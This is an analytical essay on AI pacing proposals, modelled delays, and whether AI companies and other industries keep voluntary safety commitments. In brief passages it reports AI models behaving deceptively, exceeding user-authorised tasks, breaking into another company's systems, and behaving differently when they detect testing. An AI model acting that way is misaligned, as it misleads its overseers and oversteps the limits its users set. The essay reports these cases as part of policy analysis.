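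A rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by a median of about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, SAR would be delayed by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

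A waiting period that applies to every new model can eventually delay a company by more than the length of one wait. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, but the company must keep using the old one for two weeks. In those two weeks it does only as much work as it could have done in one week with the new model, so its next model arrives a week late. The company falls another week behind with each generation, which puts it two weeks behind after two generations and four weeks behind after four. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but in both cases the later milestone slips further because the company has waited more often.

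In the example, the effect isn't larger because research continues during the wait and the model the company has to use is only slightly worse than its newest one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give the same explanation for their results from the AI Futures Project's model. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, a later milestone, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

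The training delay happens only once, and research continues throughout, so when pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. If the estimate of two to three days is right, that research makes up for most of the six weeks, whether or not any rival takes advantage of the delay.

Lifland cautions that the medians come from wide distributions and that the model probably slightly understates the effect of the training delay. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule are generous, because they assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

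A delay can also make a later breach more tempting. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds up an "overhang" of progress that a company could use but doesn't. If the company abandons its restraint, it can advance very quickly for a while, or rivals can if the unused methods leak. The overhang grows for as long as the company keeps its word, which raises d, the payoff from breaking the promise in the worked example. Larsen and colleagues still think a slowdown is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good.

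### A follower that learns from the leader

How long could a leader stop altogether before someone overtook it? The economist Li Gan models this for two countries. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share, k, of the capability gap, G, every month. In the simplest version, where a stays constant, the follower catches a halted leader after

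T = (1/k) · ln(1 + kG/a) months.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn, so near the end it has to rely on its own research. A follower that used diffusion to keep pace six months behind will need longer than six months to catch up. If about 80% of its speed came from diffusion, it needs about 12 months. A follower that did all its own research needs only six.

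Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, puts the initial share of diffusion at 81%. Gan calculated this figure rather than measuring it, taking the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from an example by the AI Futures Project and working out how much the follower would have to be learning from the leader for both to be true. With the same catch-up time, the simple version gives 94% for a four-month gap and 58% for an eight-month gap.

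How much of a delay a follower cancels depends heavily on how quickly it catches up. If the leader halts for 18 months, a follower that catches up in 12 months cancels a third of the delay, and one that catches up in six cancels two-thirds. These fractions may be too high for a follower that depends on diffusion, since it will advance more slowly once it has nobody to learn from.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In Gan's example, it stays ahead if it puts 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This is possible because the follower's research is slow, at about 13% of the leader's pace when they have equally capable AI. The gap still narrows, so the leader has less time to spare if it later wants to stop.

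Better security would give the leader more time. Halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. If Anthropic uses its delay to make its models and methods harder to steal, any later pause could last longer, so the delay may be worth more than two or three days.

### Why time runs out during a joint pause

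If both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause it has 12 months. It has less time later on, even though neither country's AI has improved, because both keep acquiring chips.

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. Four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts one year into the pause has twice the capacity of one that starts immediately, and catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts two years in catches up in 5.7 months. The catch-up time doesn't halve each year because diffusion doesn't depend on how many chips the follower has.

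Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without a response. If the other country catches it in time, both race and the cheat gets 1. With a probability q of getting caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − q) + q,

so q must be at least about 32%.

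If inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m per month, the probability that they discover it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). To reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both comply instead of racing. The highest rate they will pay for is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month, and at that rate inspectors need about 6.9 months to reach 32%. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

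If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford to monitor at twice the rate, and inspectors need only about 3.4 months. Cooperation is then possible until month 31.8. The agreement doesn't break down at that point, because only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain and a country that cheats doesn't have time to catch up before both resume. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the original example, inspectors need 13.8 months, and the countries can't reach an agreement at all.

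These scenario inputs are illustrative, not estimates, and Gan writes that the values the two countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes to the inputs shift the dates substantially. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its research, or if compute doubles every three months. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it.

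A greater risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier to sustain. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the scenario behind the rest of Gan's model, the chance is 80%, and a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so monitoring couldn't deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to race credible, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4.

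Gan also assumes that the follower gains something important by overtaking the paused leader. But in the example, the leader still reaches TED-AI first even if it waits out all 36 months, because it does research so much faster once it resumes. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for military purposes.

The steady loss of response time is a more robust result than any of the dates. It occurs in every variant where the leader has any time to respond, and it means that inspectors would have to become faster or cheaper as the pause went on.

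### Which rivals are closer to the model

Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project, so neither model is independent evidence for the other. The leader in Gan's model can halt all its capability research, whereas Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one AI model. The 12-month catch-up time is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic's delay achieved.

The leading American companies look more like equals than like Gan's leader and follower. Amodei estimates that they are only a few months apart, and they have large supplies of chips, do most of their own research and hire one another's staff. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. If American companies are two or three months apart, a company that halted alone for a year could expect its rivals to make up for most of the delay.

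If Anthropic was at least six weeks ahead, its rivals did not have time to make up for any of its six-week delay. OpenAI had also delayed a model that autumn, which would have further limited how much rivals could make up for.

China more closely resembles Gan's follower. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Its chip shortage and the copying that Anthropic alleges suggest that it has limited compute and learns a good deal from the leader.

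Nobody has measured how much it learns, though. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of American frontier models at lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). A cheap model may result as much from good research as from copying. Comparisons between released models also leave out models that companies use only internally, and Amodei's figures are his own judgement, while he has a stake in the argument. On the other hand, one reader of StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind since American ones made copying harder.

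### Is slowing down at home enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want American companies to slow down, but they disagree about how much this can achieve without China. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

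In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer on China as saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and that its lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown is probably enough, though he concedes that Amodei never says so. This reading may be slightly unfair, since coordination with China is the third step of Amodei's plan. But the AI Futures Project thinks that coordination should come much sooner. In its view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

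The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would resume only if China seemed determined to race no matter what, and would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing.

Most of the disagreement is about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is six to twelve months, and China would need about twice that long to catch a halted leader, as in Gan's example, the United States could just about gain that time by stopping on its own. But every American frontier company would have to stop, and the country would have lost its whole lead by the end. If learning to build these systems safely takes many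 years, no plausible lead is long enough.

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would cause a delay of much less than a year. He also wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Blocking them could cause a longer delay, but officials would have to judge when a model was safe enough, and Lifland doubts that they can avoid contested decisions given the state of the science. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development.

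Gan's results give another reason for caution about waiting periods. If a follower is racing, requiring the leader to do its research with older models makes the leader's own development safer but raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. Most of the delay comes late in takeoff, when AI is already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Limiting research to 5% of compute and raising safety work to 25% spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the probability to 41%.

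In Gan's example, whether China joins a pause makes little difference for the first year. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. But a joint pause can continue for longer, and after 24 months it lowers the probability to 7%. These figures all assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely completed its development. If the follower goes on to complete its own development, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79%, so the extra time does almost no good unless the follower also learns to build its AI safely.

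## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Estimates of what a delay achieves assume that the company actually delays. AI companies have been making safety promises for more than three years, long enough to have a track record, but much of that record consists of what they have chosen to publish about themselves.

### Sixteen companies, eight commitments

The broadest evidence covers companies' commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of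 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They had promised to store the weights securely, limit access to staff who need it and run a programme to detect insider threats. Their average score was either 17% or 23%, because the paper is inconsistent about whether Palantir, a defence software company, met all three indicators or none. At least ten of the 16 companies did not publish enough evidence to show that they met any of the three. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero.

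Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of them didn't make such models and passed automatically. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

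The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. The difference may therefore have more to do with being a large frontier developer than with signing early.

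A company can keep its promises and still score low, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it in detail. A high score doesn't prove good conduct. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what a company did. For some promises, more disclosure might not help much. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, so even complete test results could be misleading.

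### The Seoul pledges

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs only days before the summit. METR's December 2025 count of companies with published frameworks lists twelve, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Their absence from the count doesn't prove they have no framework, and not all of them train frontier models. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before Inflection signed.

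So most signatories kept the part of the pledge that required a document by a set date. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept the more important promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and does most of the testing, so outsiders would rarely know if a company had crossed one.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

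In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this over that period. The amount was fixed in 2023, so if OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, the promised share would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI didn't say how much the team would get each year.

Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into the four-year commitment.

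That August, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This could be more computing than OpenAI first promised, but it covers a much wider range of work, which might include stopping a chatbot from giving abusive answers. Neither version gave outsiders a way to check the figure. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke the original promise, and the new wording made it harder to say so.

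### Late safety reports

Companies have also been unreliable about publishing safety reports, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of their chips. In the White House commitments, they promised to publish reports on all significant new models within scope, covering each model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model, a rather thin one, about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it was "not a frontier model". The original White House text, from July 2023, covered models more powerful than existing models such as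 GPT-4. GPT-4.1 was in scope if that means models on the market in July 2023, but arguably not if it means models on the market when GPT-4.1 was released.

Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the Seoul pledge, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a report until August, after people had been using the model for six weeks. The criticism from rivals may have helped prompt the report, which would be slight evidence that companies can restrain one another.

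Google's defense depended on how it interpreted the word "experimental," and OpenAI's on how it interpreted "frontier." A safety report takes some staff time to write, but a company that won't launch without one may have to postpone the launch, which can be expensive when a rival is about to release something.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

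It isn't clear that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed any threshold OpenAI set under the Seoul pledge, so the decision may have gone beyond what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

This is good evidence that a company will hold back a finished model while its rivals are free to release theirs. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, particularly for a company whose models had broken into another company's systems that summer.

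### Anthropic's refusal

The most expensive promise in the record was about what a customer could do with Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

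Anthropic let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the department used its models. Anthropic could therefore keep its own promise only if the department also kept its promise to respect the limits.

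In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". thezvi calls this phrase highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

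Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused and gave a reason for each limit. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Current models were also too unreliable to choose and attack targets without people involved. Amodei accepted that the department could pick another supplier and offered to help it switch smoothly, which made it easier for the department to leave. A company that cared mainly about its bargaining position might have threatened to cut off access immediately.

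On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. After receiving the formal letter, Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude directly in the department's contracts, and so did not affect most customers.

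### What the rival agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms. The department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where the law or the department's rules require human control. Anthropic's limit applied whether or not the law required human control.

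At first, the contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data. This addresses the legal gap Amodei had pointed out, although words such as "intentionally" leave room for argument. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

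OpenAI says its contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's had. It runs the models in the cloud, controls its own safety software and has staff with security clearance involved, so it can check for breaches in a way Anthropic could not. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract doesn't allow. It also says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. These are real advantages if OpenAI uses them. But if it detected a breach, it would still have to be willing to confront its customer, and it had just seen what happened when Anthropic confronted its own.

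The department therefore accepted some limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own. It may have cared less about the two uses than about who decides whether to allow them, since OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. OpenAI says it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company.

### How easily the department switched

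Under the outside option principle, the department had reason to accept Anthropic's limits only if a restricted Claude was worth more to it than a rival's model, after allowing for the difficulty of switching. Switching was hard at first because Claude was part of Maven, the system Palantir runs for analysing military intelligence. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

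The department took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's tools. It had planned to finish by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was in so many systems, as 정 reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). It had stopped using the tools by early October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

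Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's technology chief said the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). Both had reasons to present it as a success. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but much of the complaint was about what the department's AI platform didn't allow, such as building agents. According to the California court, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in August, so rivals may not have been a complete substitute.

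Anthropic kept its promise, but the military lost little as a result. How much the promise restrained military use of AI depends on what the replacement suppliers allow. If a rival allows exactly the uses that Anthropic refused, the refusal prevents none of them. If OpenAI's limits work as it describes, they preserve part of what Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get them.

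### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor, but not that it could penalize a rejected one so broadly.

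The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the case under the other law, had refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

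Here the government reduced c, the payoff from keeping a promise, whereas in the worked example a company loses money after breaking one. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, far more than its agreement with the department was worth. If the designation stands, other companies will have a reason not to adopt limits that a powerful customer might dislike.

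### Cheap promises and hard exits

Companies have a better record on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments described their models' capabilities, while few showed that they had met the more demanding security promises. But companies have also published safety reports late, even though that promise was easy to keep, and Anthropic kept its limits on military use at great expense.

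OpenAI's compute pledge was easier to abandon than Anthropic's limits, because nobody outside OpenAI could see which team was using its chips. To drop its limits, Anthropic would have had to sign a new contract in the middle of a public argument, and employees who had joined because of its principles would have found out quickly. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its equally public promise to pause in the same month that it refused the Pentagon. Anthropic could lose the department's business and stay at the frontier, but it didn't expect to stay there through a long pause. The kind of loss a company faces for keeping a commitment may therefore matter as much as the size of the loss.

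A handful of cases can't show whether AI companies have generally kept their voluntary commitments. These cases are well known because something went wrong or somebody lost a lot, so they leave out promises that companies quietly kept and breaches that nobody discovered. Companies also choose what to promise, and are likely to avoid promises they expect to be hard to keep. A good record on easy promises is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave if keeping one meant falling behind competitors.

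Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each part and what they changed as a result. With enough of these reports, researchers could compare commitments that companies made at the same time, including those the press never covered.

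## What other industries' voluntary codes show

Some industries have had voluntary codes for decades, long enough for researchers to measure their effects. The results vary widely and seem to depend largely on what a company could gain by leaving or ignoring its code, and on whether anyone could stop it.

### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed chemical companies in general, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

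The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no targets. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a member had to keep reducing its waste and emissions but decided for itself by how much. It could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member but never had, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It was lenient partly because competition law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

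A company that ignored the codes therefore kept all the benefits of membership. King and Lenox tested whether members improved anyway. They used the reports that American plants must file with the government on their releases of toxic chemicals, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Companies outside the association served as the comparison group.

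The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990 the yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. They are cautious about claiming the programme did harm. When they used a method relying on the few companies that joined or left during the period, members' slower progress relative to their industry was no longer statistically significant.

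Comparing members of the programme with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join, and those that joined might have had plants that were harder to clean up. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey may make membership more attractive to the company, but shouldn't directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. The data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset almost four years of progress.

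The exact figure may not be very reliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. But neither they nor King and Lenox found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a much smaller figure of 0.66 accidents. An explosion injures a company's own staff and stops its production, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. The programme may therefore have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

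The association later tightened the programme. From 2005, members had to renew their certificates every three years and hire independent auditors, who visited their headquarters and plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, point out that the auditors certified a company's management system, not its emissions. In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical companies across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

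Changes in the law may partly explain this result. Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so by then members were promising little that the law didn't already require of their competitors. But the result is also a reason for caution about audits, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without finding out whether they work.

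Frontier safety frameworks resemble early Responsible Care in that each company sets its own thresholds and does most of the testing. Embedded evaluators could do better than the chemical auditors if they examine the models and not only the paperwork. But AI companies lack the chemical industry's legal duty to report a comparable measure of harm from every site. Without such data, nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI.

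### Nuclear plants that can't move

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The owners were hostages of each other because another serious accident, even at the worst-run plant, could have turned the public and the government against every plant.

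The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 disaster, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing. INPO paid its own staff as much as the industry did, so it could hire people who knew how to run a reactor.

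Once a year INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. Chemical executives also pressured one another at meetings, but they had only each company's self-assessment to go on.

The grades also affected what plants paid for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged well-run plants less. The insurer also required plants to belong to INPO or show equally good oversight. No utility had ever tried to leave INPO, and the Commission expected that any that did would soon face losing its insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must also share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power,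 calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly.

A utility can't move a reactor to a place with easier rules. Being careful also lost it few customers, because most American utilities then had a local monopoly at prices set by state regulators. In the worked example of the incentive to keep a promise, leaving brought very little gain, and no unbound rival added to the disadvantage of restraint.

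INPO's best-known test was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The Commission describes the case as proof of INPO's power because INPO's criticism helped force several top executives out of their jobs. A letter from INPO's president, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the federal regulator on the company's behalf, gives a less flattering chronology. INPO reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5, and complained that management was defensive. In late 1986 it raised the grade to a 4.

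On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from engineers Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had already told the company's managers, without success. The company later learned of allegations that operators had played video games at work and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. INPO gave the plant another 5 that September. In January 1988 INPO's president asked the company to send his findings to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the regulator.

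The Deepwater Horizon commission writes that a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, however, the shutdown order came 15 months after the inspection that led to the first 5. By then, more than two years of private expert criticism had not fixed the plant. It took whistleblowers and a regulator with the power to close it. INPO contributed more afterwards, when an industry panel it had organised condemned the company's restart plan and the company could no longer ignore the criticism.

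It is also unclear how much of the later improvement INPO caused. Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by 2010, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen sharply. But every utility belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group like the one in the chemical studies, and federal rules became stricter over the same period. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how nuclear power and finance manage risk, also credit INPO's monitoring and incentives. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

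Like nuclear operators, AI companies are few, need scarce expertise and, to some extent, fear that one company's disaster will bring restrictions on all of them. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so one can profit when a rival has to stop. They have no common insurer that would refuse to cover a company without inspections, and no American regulator can yet close an AI laboratory as the nuclear regulator closed Peach Bottom.

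AI developers are closer to the oil industry in those respects. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies could simply copy INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, because their technology changes quickly, they guard it from one another and they worry about competition law. It still recommended a safety institute, but one separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. In 2011 the industry set up its safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute.

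### Agreements that no court will enforce

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to raise prices or limit output. Each member could win customers by secretly charging a little less, and the cartel can't sue a member that does. In most countries the agreement itself is illegal. Cartels exist anyway, which shows that companies sometimes keep promises no court will enforce, even when they could gain by breaking them.

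Many cartels last for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of cartels in different industries and periods. An earlier version of the paper put their average duration at about five years. A steady collapse rate of a fifth per year would produce that average, but the real pattern is more uneven, with many cartels breaking up almost at once and others surviving for a decade or more.

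Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the biggest challenges for cartels are new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions change, though cheating does end some cartels. High prices attract companies that never joined the agreement. Members may also disagree about their shares when demand drops or one of them finds a cheaper way to produce. Many price wars that look like punishment for cheating are part of the bargaining over these shares.

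Successful cartels put a lot of work into their organisation. In one of Levenstein and Suslow's samples, which covers international cartels of the 1990s, members exchanged sales figures to detect cheating in about four-fifths of the cartels and had a scheme for compensating one another in a third. Members who didn't trust each other's figures often had a trade association collect them.

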